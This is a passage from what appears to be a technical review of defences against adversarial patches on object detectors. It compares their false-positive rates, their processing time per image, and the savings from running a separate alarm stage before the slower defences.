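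NAPGuard seems to avoid this trade-off, since it was also among the three best defences under attack. But the benchmark results may overstate its performance, because its training backgrounds came from the same two image collections as the benchmark's images.

### Covering the wrong parts of an image

Jing, Wang and colleagues argue in *False Positives Matter* (2026) that a stable mAP on clean images is not enough to show that a defence is harmless, because a detector can still find every pedestrian after the defence has blacked out their faces. Two of them had led the work on PAD, so they are also criticising their own evaluation of that defence.

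They compared the area each defence marked with the true patch area, using three patches that hide people. One of their measures is the share of images with noticeable false positives. An image counts if

FP > 0.1 × TP

FP is the number of ordinary pixels the defence marks by mistake, and TP is the number of patch pixels it marks. If a defence marks 1,500 pixels of a patch, it can mark up to 150 ordinary pixels before the image counts. If it misses the patch, one ordinary pixel marked by mistake is enough for the image to count.

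| Defence | Images with noticeable false positives | Share of marked pixels outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3–6% | 3–7% |
| Jedi | 2–15% | 59–80% |
| PAD | 88–93% | 57–62% |
| NutNet | 95–99.7% | 64–90% |

PAD covered ordinary parts of the scene in about nine out of ten attacked images, and more than half of the area it marked was not patch. These figures don't show how much PAD covers when there is no patch, but about the same share of pixels passes its threshold in either case. Yet on clean images, PAD changed mAP by no more than 0.1 points for any of the three detectors in the same paper.

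Jing and colleagues blame the false positives on a lack of semantic understanding. Their defence, SATED, uses a multimodal language model to find regions that look added to the scene and to check whether each one is related to its surroundings before removing anything. A segmentation network then traces each confirmed patch, and an image generator fills it in. SATED produced noticeable false positives in 1% to 5% of the images. However, its own designers ran the tests, and running three large networks in a row is unlikely to be fast.

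### Time per image

A defence also costs time on every image it processes. Zheng and colleagues measured the following times.

| Defence | Time per image |
|---|---|
| SAC | 44 ms |
| NutNet | 71 ms |
| Jedi | 3.4 s |
| DIFFender | 12.2 s |
| PAD | about 30 s |

A camera that records 30 frames per second produces a frame every 33 ms. Even SAC is slightly too slow to process every frame, and NutNet could process about 14 per second. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 47 metres while Jedi processes one image, and over 400 metres while PAD does.

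PAD could run faster than it does in the published code, which Jing and colleagues describe as a version "without parallel acceleration". A parallel version could compute many windows of the heat map at once, but it would have to be about 900 times faster to process images as quickly as the camera captures them.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues left PAD out of their timing chart because it was much slower than the other methods. They found that Saliuitl's running time rises roughly in line with the number of thresholds. With few thresholds it is almost as fast as Themis, but with many it can be slower than the certified defences.

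### What a separate alarm saves

Saliuitl starts its recovery stage only after its detection stage flags an image, which limits the damage to clean images. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that recovery takes notably longer than detection, so skipping it also saves time.

The small network that computes the alarm's score needs less than 2 ms, but grouping the strong neurons into clusters takes far longer. The clustering is also slower on clean images, which are the most common, than on attacked ones. The version that only counts the strong neurons would be faster, but with single patches on ImageNet it raised the lost prediction rate from 0.7% to 1.3%.

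A designer could put a similar alarm in front of another defence, much as Naseer and colleagues recommended for LGS. Suppose the alarm goes off on 3% of clean frames and catches 9 of the 10 attacks in the earlier example. PAD would then process 309 frames instead of 10,000. At 30 seconds per frame, this would take about 2.6 hours instead of 83, not counting the alarm's running time. PAD could spoil at most 300 clean frames, or about 90 if its 30% rate applied to the frames that set off the alarm.

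At 30 frames per second, the 10,000 frames are less than six minutes of video. The alarm would make PAD practical for reviewing recordings but not for driving, because the car would still have to wait 30 seconds for each flagged frame.
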